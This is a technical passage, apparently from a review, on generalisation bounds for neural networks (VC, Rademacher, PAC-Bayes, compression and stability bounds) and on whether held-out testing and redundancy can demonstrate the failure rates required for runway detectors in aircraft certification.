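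Other results from 2026 extend the theory to new kinds of model. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) bounds the VC dimension of transformers. GPT Astra found the main proof technique for *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (2026). Neither result changes the calculation for a ReLU network.

### Rademacher complexity

VC dimension reflects the worst possible set of images, whereas Rademacher complexity depends on the images at hand. Toss a fair coin for each training image to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, then find the model whose errors best match the signs. The average of this best match over all coin tosses is

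R = E[max over f of (1/n) × (σ₁ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + σₙℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ))],

and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for every model in the class. A class with one model has R = 0. If a class can produce any pattern of errors, R is ½ and the bound exceeds 100 per cent. The networks that fitted random labels are close to this extreme. The theorem itself is not in doubt: *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) lists a version that researchers have verified in the proof checker Lean 4.

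Restricting the class by the size of the weights instead of their number can give a smaller R. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most ‖w‖, the bound is of order ‖w‖/(γ√n), which doesn't include the number of weights. Here γ is the margin by which the classifier gets its training examples right. Researchers hoped that similar bounds for deep networks would explain why networks with millions of weights generalise, since training might find solutions with small weights.

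### The dispute over uniform convergence

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested two leading norm-based bounds on five-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, but both bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many images would cut the error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds rose because they depend on how far the weights move from their starting values, and that distance grew with the training set. These networks were trained on one image at a time; the bounds scaled better with larger batches.

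They then argued that uniform convergence itself is the problem. Their simplest example is a linear classifier for two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates drawn from a bell curve with variance 32/D. The signal is like the runway markings, and the noise is like random variation in the pixels. Gradient descent, starting from zero, gives the signal coordinates the weights 2nu. The weights on the noise coordinates are the sum of each training example's noise multiplied by its label.

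On a new input, the signal adds 4y to the output, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about one input in 25,000.

Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a set that was just as likely to be drawn, because the bell curve is symmetric. Yet the classifier trained on the original set gets every reversed example wrong. Its weights contain a copy of each original example's noise, so on that example the noise adds about 32y to the output, for a total of about 36y. On the reversed example, the noise subtracts the same amount, and the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y.

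A uniform bound has to hold for every model in the class on every training set outside a fraction δ. Even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns, all with true error near zero, the bound must still cover some of them on reversed versions of their own training sets. Their measured error there is 100 per cent, so the bound on the gap between measured and true error must be close to 100 per cent. Excluding the reversed sets doesn't work, because each is also an ordinary training set for another classifier.

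Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on random test points was small and fell with more training data.

The argument relies on the reversed set, where the classifier looks worse than it really is, but an aircraft maker worries more about a classifier that looks better than it is. The argument does not rule out a bound that only limits how far true error can exceed training error, which is the direction that matters most for safety. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but note that existing techniques bound the difference in both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. Their result also leaves open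 whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties on large weights.

Negrea and colleagues reply that uniform convergence can still do part of the work if one applies it to a simpler stand-in for the trained model. For any stand-in g, the gap of the trained model f splits into three parts:

For any two models f and g, the true error of f minus the training error of f equals [true error of f − true error of g] + [true error of g − training error of g] + [training error of g − training error of f].

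Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. In the linear example, g can be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This g makes no errors on any data, so the second and third parts vanish, leaving only the error of one in 25,000 that the noise causes. Negrea and colleagues analyse linear regression with more features than examples in this way. Their g is the model that the same training data would have produced without noise in the labels.

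The reply shows that uniform convergence can still be used in proofs, but it doesn't give the developer of a runway detector a numerical bound. Bounding the first part requires knowing how the noise is distributed and what the network would have learned without it. The linear example specifies both, but nobody knows them for photographs of runways.

The dispute continues. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that we should not expect any single classical mechanism to explain all observed generalisation. *Deep lifts* (2026) looks for the explanation in the networks instead of the training method, by studying networks with random weights that happen to fit the training data.

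### Why tight bounds need assumptions

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that when the class is large compared with the data, no formula that uses only the training set and the trained network can predict the true error for all data distributions and training methods. If n is at most d/2, every such formula is off by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in a large share of cases. This bound is 12.5 percentage points at n = d/2 and approaches 25 for much smaller n.

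Suppose the class can shatter a set of d images, and new images are drawn uniformly from that set. Training on n of them leaves at least d − n unseen. The unseen images could have any labels, so the trained network may get them all right, or it may do no better than guessing and have a true error of about (d − n)/(2d). The training set and the network are identical in both cases, so a formula that depends only on them must give the same number for both. In at least one case, that number is off by at least half the difference between the two true errors.

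Adding a full description of the training method to the formula helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if a method learns certain families of functions well, no formula can estimate its true error accurately on every distribution. They discuss how far this applies to published bounds, and one can object that runway labels are not arbitrary. A bound could well be tight for a particular detector and real runway images, but proving this would require an assumption about those images or the training method, which would give up the main advantage of the bounds in this section. The theorem does not apply to held-out images, because they provide new information about the labels.

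### Fragile measures

A bound that is far too large to be a guarantee might still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks to compare over 40 generalisation measures. Some were promising, and others failed surprisingly. A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), tested 24 measures under many different changes to the training set-up. Every measure was always wrong about whether generalisation would improve or worsen under at least one type of change.

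Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined how much the measures change when the test error stays the same. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and calculated the network's path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Many researchers consider it the strongest norm-based measure.

| Training method | Step size | Path norm |
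|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵, falls steadily with more data |
| Adam | 0.01 | near 10⁻¹, no steady trend |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 10⁵ to 10⁶, falls by four orders of magnitude |

Test error barely differed across the three. With Adam at the larger step size, the path norm also kept rising after the network had fitted every training image.

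Part of the cause is that many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying all the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged but can make a norm ten times larger. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce exactly the same predictions at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes.

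They consider the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can find different solutions. They agree that it should respond when the predictions change, but not when the predictions and test error stay essentially the same. In their comparison, measures based on the number of weights were stable, but the bounds they give require billions of images.

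A developer could therefore lower the path norm of a runway detector a millionfold by switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam, without making the detector any better at finding runways. A certification authority would learn little from the lower path norm, or from setting an upper limit on it.

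## Generalisation bounds for one trained network

A generalisation bound can be much smaller if it depends on the trained network instead of the size of the model. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the distance between the trained weights and a guess made in advance. Compression bounds depend on the number of bits needed to describe the network, and stability bounds depend on how much the network changes when the developer swaps one training image. All three still assume i.i.d. examples.

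### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights for every image from a probability distribution Q, called the posterior. Q is usually a bell curve centred on the trained weights. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes another distribution over weights, called the prior P. It is often a bell curve centred on the starting weights. The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, but the theorem allows any P and any Q.

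The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. It is the average of ln(Q(v)/P(v)) over weights v drawn from Q, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. If both are bell curves with standard deviation σ in every weight, with Q centred on w and P on w₀, it equals ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²).

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, gives the theorem in a form due to Catoni and Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training images, every Q satisfies

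kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Both errors are averages over Q. The small kl compares two error rates q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The guaranteed upper bound on the true error is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose n = 60,000, the training error is 2 per cent, KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is (5,000 + 9.2)/60,000 = 0.0835, and kl(0.02‖p) reaches this value at p = 0.134. The true error is therefore at most 13.4 per cent. With a KL of zero the bound would be 2.3 per cent, so nearly all of the gap between the training error and the bound comes from the KL term. With a KL of 5,000 but only LARD's 14,433 images, the bound would be 35 per cent.

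Adding more noise to the weights reduces the KL, but the noisier network would make more errors on the training images. With σ = 0.03, a KL of 5,000 means that training moved the weights a total distance of 3 from the centre of the prior. Doubling σ would cut that KL to a quarter. A network may tolerate only a little noise, however. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Escaping Parameter Space* that noise with σ = 0.01 lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 67 per cent.

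The proof shows why P must not depend on the training images. It starts from the inequality that, for any function g of the weights, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Let g(w) be n times the kl between the training error and the true error of w. For any w fixed in advance, the average of e^g over all possible training sets is at most 2√n. If P is also fixed in advance, the same bound holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^g under P exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Substituting 2√n/δ for this average in the first inequality, dividing by n and using the convexity of kl gives the theorem. If P depended on the images, it could give more probability to weights that happen to have low error on them, and the bound of 2√n would no longer hold.

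A developer who ignored this rule could set P equal to Q after training, which would make the KL zero. For a network that had memorised 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, with too little noise to cause training errors, the formula would then give a false bound of at most 0.02 per cent on the true error, which is actually about 90 per cent.

The developer may, however, learn P from one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. n is then the number of examples in the second part. For runway images, the two parts should come from different airports so that P does not depend on the runways used to calculate the bound.

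### Compression bounds

The union bound in the previous section gave each of M models an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. A compression bound gives larger shares to networks with shorter descriptions. A network that takes C bits to describe gets the share δ × 2^(−C). These shares add up to at most δ, provided no description is the beginning of another. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all such networks at once,

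true error − training error ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is close to a special case of PAC-Bayes in which P gives each network probability 2^(−C) and Q puts all its probability on one network, so the KL divergence is C ln 2.

For LARD's 14,433 images and δ = 0.01, a network that can be described in 1,000 bits has a gap of at most 16 percentage points. A million weights of 32 bits each take 32 million bits and give the vacuous bound of 2,800 per cent mentioned earlier. To shorten the description, researchers let training change the weights in only a few directions and quantise the changes, rounding each to one of a few permitted values. The description doesn't have to include anything fixed before the data arrived, such as the random starting weights or a network that someone else trained on other images.

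Sample compression, introduced above with VC dimension, gives a similar bound. If training on 500 chosen images produces the same network as training on the full training set, the remaining images serve almost as a test set. The bound adds a penalty that grows with the number of ways to choose the 500.

### Algorithmic stability

A training method has uniform stability β if replacing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

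true loss − training loss ≤ β + (2nβ + 1)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where both losses are averages. The first term comes from a swap. A new image and a training image are draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the average situation unchanged, and the exchange can alter the loss by at most β. The second term allows for an unlucky training set.

β has to be tiny. With 14,433 images and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed gap is 3.8 percentage points if β = 1/n. If β = 1/√n, or about 0.8 per cent, it is roughly 300 points. A pass-or-fail loss such as the five-pixel rule is useless here, because β equals 1 as soon as one swap can turn a single right answer into a wrong one. A runway detector would need a continuous loss, for example the largest corner error, capped at 20 pixels and divided by 20.

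Proving that β is small for a deep network is hard. The usual proofs for gradient descent assume a smooth loss and small or shrinking steps, and networks that train at the edge of stability violate those assumptions. Göring and colleagues instead measure stability by training again without a fifth of the training images and counting how often the new network and the original classify fresh images differently. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the two networks differed on 1.2 per cent of the fresh images.

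The bound for the original network is the sum of three rates, each with a margin for chance. The first is the error rate of a simple rule on the left-out images. The rule gives each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar representations in the network. The second is how often this rule and the retrained network give different labels, and the third is how often the retrained and original networks do. For the ResNet-50, the bound is 12.4 per cent and the measured error is 4.3 per cent. A developer of a runway detector could use the same method by leaving out all the images from some airports.

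### The numbers since 2017

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first widely cited non-vacuous bounds for neural networks in 2017, by choosing Q to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. The table's rows up to 2022 come from a comparison by Göring and colleagues. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The rows are only roughly comparable because they concern different networks.

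| Work | Dataset | Measured error | Guaranteed error | Object of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | MNIST | about 2.5% | about 17% | Randomised network |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | MNIST | about 1% | about 46% | Compressed network |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | Randomised network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | MNIST | about 1% | 11.6% | Compressed network |
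| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | not listed | about 58.2% | Compressed network |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Original network |
| Göring and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Original network |

The bounds are now close to the measured error on small, easy images but looser on harder tasks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

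PAC-Bayes bounds can be loose because rescaling a network's weights can greatly increase the KL, like many weight norms, even when the network's outputs stay the same. For example, multiplying all the weights into a ReLU by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten doesn't change the outputs. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give an algorithm that finds the rescaling of the posterior with the smallest KL, for the usual Gaussian prior centred on zero. The prior stays fixed, so the theorem still applies. In tests on MNIST networks with an average test error of 2.5 per cent and a CIFAR-10 network with an error of 14 per cent, the KL typically fell to a quarter of its value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds useful.

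The largest networks with non-vacuous bounds are language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, start from Qwen3.5-4B, a pre-trained model with about four billion weights. In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and the model learns from the result. They first train a "teacher" with many adjustable numbers this way, then train a "student" with only 3,984 to imitate it. They round each of the student's numbers to one of five values. The changes to the original model take up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte.

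The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. For mathematics, with 7,726 bits and 456,285 problems, the compression formula alone gives a gap of 7.7 points. For database queries, the bound on the training reward, which runs from −1 to 1, is 0.56, compared with a measured 0.64.

The bound can leave the starting model's four billion weights uncounted only if that model doesn't depend on the examples in the bound. The general-knowledge set includes public benchmarks such as MMLU, which may have been in the starting model's training data. If they were, the proof would not apply to general knowledge. The same problem could arise for a runway detector built on a pre-trained image network, if the network had already been trained on the airport pictures used in the bound.

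### Guarantees for stand-ins

Most of these theorems apply to a randomised version of the network, not to the fixed network at the centre of Q that most engineers would rather install. A randomised runway detector could put the corners in slightly different places each time it processed the same image, and its guarantee would cover only the average over those random choices.

An extra condition can extend the guarantee to the fixed network. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, state a known version for classifiers. The random weight changes must, with probability at least one half, move no output by as much as γ/4 on any input. The true error of the fixed network is then at most the share of training examples that it gets wrong or gets right by a margin of γ or less, plus

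4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ))/(n − 1)).

In the worked example, this term alone is 116 percentage points. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the fixed network's error, even though the same KL bounds the randomised network's error at 13.4 per cent.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a more practical link. If a network f is wrong about an image, then either the stand-in h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

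true error of f ≤ true error of h + probability that f and h disagree.

The developer can bound the first term with any of the theorems above and estimate the second from new unlabelled images. The original network needs no modification. This method has been applied to an MNIST network with a test error of 0.5 per cent and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.8 per cent.

| How Bazinet and colleagues bounded the stand-in's error | Guaranteed error of original, MNIST | Guaranteed error of original, CIFAR-10 |
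|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The method works poorly when the original network is much better than its stand-in. On CIFAR-10 the compressed stand-in had a test error of 15.0 per cent, 9.1 points more than the original. The two must therefore disagree on at least 9.1 per cent of the images, so the sum of the stand-in's error and the disagreement rate can't fall below about 24 per cent, even with unlimited data. The inequality treats every disagreement as an error by the original, although the original is right in many of these cases.

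PAC-Bayes and compression also contribute little to the best results in the table. The random-subset method is an ordinary held-out test of the stand-in. In the PAC-Bayes run on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues learned the prior from 60 or 70 per cent of the training set. The KL was only 1.6, which means the stand-in had hardly moved from its prior, so the bound was close to a held-out test of a network trained on that part of the data. They report that with compression, too, the stand-in improved only slightly, if at all, after its initial training.

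### The dispute over quantisation error

Lotfi and colleagues claim in the title of their 2022 paper that its bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation. Zhang and Louis dispute this after separating the bound into its parts. The compressed network makes many errors on the training images, whereas the original usually makes almost none. As the training set grows, the compressed network's training error rises towards its test error, while the KL term barely changes on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the tightness comes mainly from quantisation error, so the bound reflects the quality of the compression more than why the original network generalises.

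They found a related problem in a common PAC-Bayes measure calculated from the weights. For a ResNet-50, it had nearly the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. They prefer a bound based on the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the training set, which does follow the difficulty of the data. But they acknowledge that this bound also covers a randomised classifier, and that their way of calculating it can't reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns.

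The main defence of compression bounds is that a guarantee can be valid without explaining anything. It even helps if the KL stays flat as the data grow, because the penalty then halves whenever the number of examples quadruples. The developer can also deploy the compressed network, so that the bound covers its quantisation error. Zhu and colleagues propose this for language models and call it "verified specialization". Their student models kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

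In aviation, this defence works only if the compressed detector is good enough to use on an aircraft. Zhang and Louis's objection defeats the claim to explain generalisation, but the guarantee for the compressed network still holds. An aircraft maker would still have to decide whether a theorem about average error justifies using a less accurate detector.

### Runway and traffic detectors

The bounds above are for classifiers and language models, not for networks that locate runways or other aircraft. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two partners for the agency, reviews generalisation bounds for aviation. Its three test cases, none of which uses a camera in flight, are transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage such as dents on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones with a network that replaces lookup tables.

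Such a calculation is mathematically possible because the PAC-Bayes and compression theorems work for any loss between 0 and 1, including the five-pixel rule for runway corners. The disagreement method also works with a small change. If the stand-in's corners are within three pixels of the truth and the original's are within two pixels of the stand-in's, then the original's are within five pixels of the truth. Comparing the original with the stand-in needs no labels, so the images for this step could come from ordinary approach videos.

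The obstacle is the small number of independent examples. Suppose a developer could describe a runway detector in 3,426 bits, the smallest size that Zhu and colleagues achieved. If the roughly 55,000 training images in LARD 2.0 were independent, the compression bound with δ = 0.01 would guarantee a gap of at most 15 percentage points. If only the training airports were independent, of which there are about 130, the bound would be about 300 points. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points from 130 airports, the developer would have to describe the detector in 8 bits. PAC-Bayes bounds are also limited by the number of airports. Even with no training errors and a KL of zero, a bound from 130 airports with δ = 0.05 guarantees only that the true error is at most 4.6 per cent.

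## Held-out tests and rare failures

The bounds in the last two sections include a penalty because the network depends on the images used to measure its error. A developer can avoid this penalty by measuring the error on images that played no part in training or choosing the network. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of weights in the network.

### Bounds from a fresh test set

Suppose the developer finishes training, leaves the weights alone, and then draws n new images independently from the distribution D. Hoeffding's inequality then applies directly, because there is only one candidate network. With probability at least 1 − δ,

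true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.0122, or about 1.2 percentage points. A network that gets 100 of these images wrong therefore has a true error of at most 2.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible chance variation, which occurs at an error rate of 50 per cent, so its bound is looser than necessary for accurate networks. If a test on n images finds k errors, the exact binomial limit is the error rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly δ. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely.

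| Errors in 10,000 images | Hoeffding limit on true error | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 1.23% | 0.047% |
| 10 | 1.32% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 2.22% | 1.18% |

If n trials produce no failures, the exact upper confidence limit p on the failure rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so p ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. For 95 per cent confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

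The rule also works with airports as the unit. LARD 2.0 has about 130 test airports. If a detector made no errors at any of them, the rule would give an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the share of airports where it would fail the same test. The best possible PAC-Bayes bound from 130 airports was twice as large.

### Choosing among models with the test set

A developer who tests k networks on the same images and keeps the best one needs the union bound again, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln k + ln(1/δ). For 100 networks and 10,000 images, the Hoeffding margin rises from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points, and the upper limit on the error rate of a network that makes no errors in the test rises from 0.030 to 0.076 per cent.

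That margin is small, but it applies only if the developer fixes the list of networks before seeing any test results. Developers more often look at a score, change something and test again. The bound then has to cover every network they might have built in response to every possible score. Suppose a developer goes through 20 rounds and sees the number of errors each time. With 10,001 possible scores per round, there are up to 10,001¹⁹ possible networks in the last round, and the margin is 9.4 points. If the developer learns only whether each network passed, and stops at the first pass, there is one possible sequence of 20 networks, and the margin is 1.7 points.

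Inspecting the failed images and adding similar ones to the training set reveals even more about the test set. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose a similar loop, in which developers estimate the error, compute a bound, and retrain with more data if the bound is too high. They warn that adding hand-picked cases may break the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. The reuse penalty also applies unless each round uses fresh test images. Daedalean's process for its landing system, as EASA describes it, avoids the problem by having independent groups create the training and test data and denying access to the test set during development.

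### Correlated video frames

Video provides many test images but few independent ones. At ten images a second, one minute of an approach yields 600 frames of the same runway in the same light. If glare hides a corner of the runway in one frame, it probably hides that corner in the next.

Let σ² be the variance of the error in a single frame, and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two of the m frames from one approach. The variance of their average is

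(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the errors on m frames each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. For independent frames the variance would be σ²/m, so the m frames are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With m = 600 and ρ = 0.5, this is 600/300.5, or about two. A faster camera would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent frames can never exceed 1/ρ.

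This calculation assumes that frames a minute apart are as correlated as adjacent frames. If the correlation is instead 0.5 between adjacent frames and halves with each further frame, the 600 frames are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. But frames a tenth of a second apart are likely to be much more alike. If the correlation is 0.99 between adjacent frames and falls by 1 per cent with each further frame, the 600 are equivalent to fewer than four independent frames.

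Treating each whole approach as one observation is safer. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including the share of wrong frames in each approach. Seventeen approaches supply about 10,000 frames, but counting approaches instead of frames widens the margin from 1.2 to 30 percentage points. Even that margin may be too narrow if several approaches were to the same runway on the same day.

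### From wrong images to failed approaches

If one wrong image were enough to make an approach fail, the probability of failure over N independent images would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability of an error on each image. With p = 1 per cent and N = 600, the probability of failure is 99.8 per cent. A landing system therefore needs a filter. In its account of the Daedalean system, EASA notes that the pose filter helps keep error probabilities from accumulating over time.

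How much a filter helps depends on how the errors cluster. A simple filter might bridge up to four wrong positions in a row, so that the guidance fails only if five consecutive images are wrong. If errors are independent and occur in 1 per cent of images, the probability that any given sequence of five is all wrong is 10⁻¹⁰. An approach contains almost 600 such sequences, so the probability of failure is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per approach.

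*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model that allows errors to persist. Its two parameters are the overall error rate p and the probability s that an error on one image is followed by an error on the next. A run of errors starts at any image with probability p(1 − s) and, once started, lasts for at least five images with probability s⁴. The expected number of runs this long in an approach is therefore about 600p(1 − s)s⁴.

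| Probability that another error follows an error | Average run of wrong images | Approaches with five wrong images in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1.01 | 1 in 17 million |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 in 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 3 |

The true error is 1 per cent in every row, so measuring the error alone can't distinguish between them. A few dozen videos of approaches would be enough to rule out the last two rows, but confirming the first row directly would take about 51 million approaches without a failure.

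Some errors last too long for any filter to remove. On some runways, the landing threshold lies well beyond the start of the pavement. A detector that wrongly marks the start of the pavement as the threshold may do so in every frame, and the filter then turns the error into a smooth, believable path.

Kaindl and Kramer propose using generalisation bounds to calculate the probability of a hazard. They call a wrong answer an error, and define a failure as the component completely losing its ability to perform its function. This definition of failure leaves out a landing display that shows a steady but wrong glide path. That may be more dangerous than a blank display, because a pilot will notice a blank display but may follow the wrong glide path.

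The last step is to convert the probability of failure per approach into a failure rate per flight hour. If an average flight lasts two hours and includes one approach, the hourly rate is half that probability.

### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). This falls to 5 per cent at rT = 3, which is the rule of three again. Demonstrating the objective of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures therefore takes 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. One aircraft flying continuously would need about 342,000 years. A test fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 30,000 years. The same fleet would need 300 years to demonstrate the objective of 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous failures. A single failure during the test would increase the required time by more than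 half.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about conventional software. Their example is a program that processes ten inputs a second and whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. That limit works out to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

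They also considered two shortcuts. One is to test faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes only 1.3 years. But flight-control programs receive at least ten inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time. For a camera system, many computers could render simulated approaches in parallel, but the result would apply only to the simulator's images.

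The other shortcut is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its faults. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as having a probability distribution. They start with an observer who considers all failure rates equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the distribution of the rate r becomes t₀e^(−rt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−rt) over this distribution gives

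probability of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again without failing. An even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours therefore requires 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

An observer with a more favourable prior (the distribution before testing) needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to believe, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system has an even chance of surviving 10⁶ hours. One prior that achieves this already gives a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test adds only 4 percentage points.

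These arguments show only that testing can't demonstrate such low rates, not that the systems are unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the target unreasonable. They note that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### Redundant networks

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining several less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli apply this approach to three separately written programs that vote on each output. Each program fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If the programs fail independently, this happens with probability 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run, or 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run a second. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

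Testing can't settle whether two programs fail together as rarely as they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each program fails once in 10⁵ hours. If the programs were independent, both would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually did so once in 10⁷ hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure.

Experiments with less reliable programs give evidence against the assumption that separately developed versions fail independently. In the best known, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If q is the probability that a version fails on a particular input, the probability that two versions both fail is the average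 of q² over the inputs. This exceeds the probability under independence, which is the square of the average of q, by the variance of q.

Suppose low sun affects 2 per cent of runway images, and a detector fails on 40 per cent of those and on 0.2 per cent of the rest. Its true error is about 1 per cent. Two such detectors, trained separately, would both fail on 0.32 per cent of images, which is 32 times the 0.01 per cent expected if their failures were independent.

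D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, and their results show how strong this effect can be. Each copy was wrong on about 24 per cent of the standard test images, but two copies disagreed on only 16 per cent. Two copies always disagree when exactly one is wrong, so each was wrong alone on at most about 8 per cent of the images. Both were therefore wrong on at least 16 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if their errors were independent, so retraining the same network with a new seed is a poor way to check its answers.

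A majority vote among detectors can be wrong more often than a single detector. Three detectors with a true error of 1 per cent each produce a wrong majority on 0.03 per cent of images if their errors are independent, but on 1.5 per cent if errors always occur in pairs. A satellite navigation receiver is a better check on a camera because glare doesn't affect it, although a mistake in the runway database could still cause errors in both.

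### Conservative Bayesian inference

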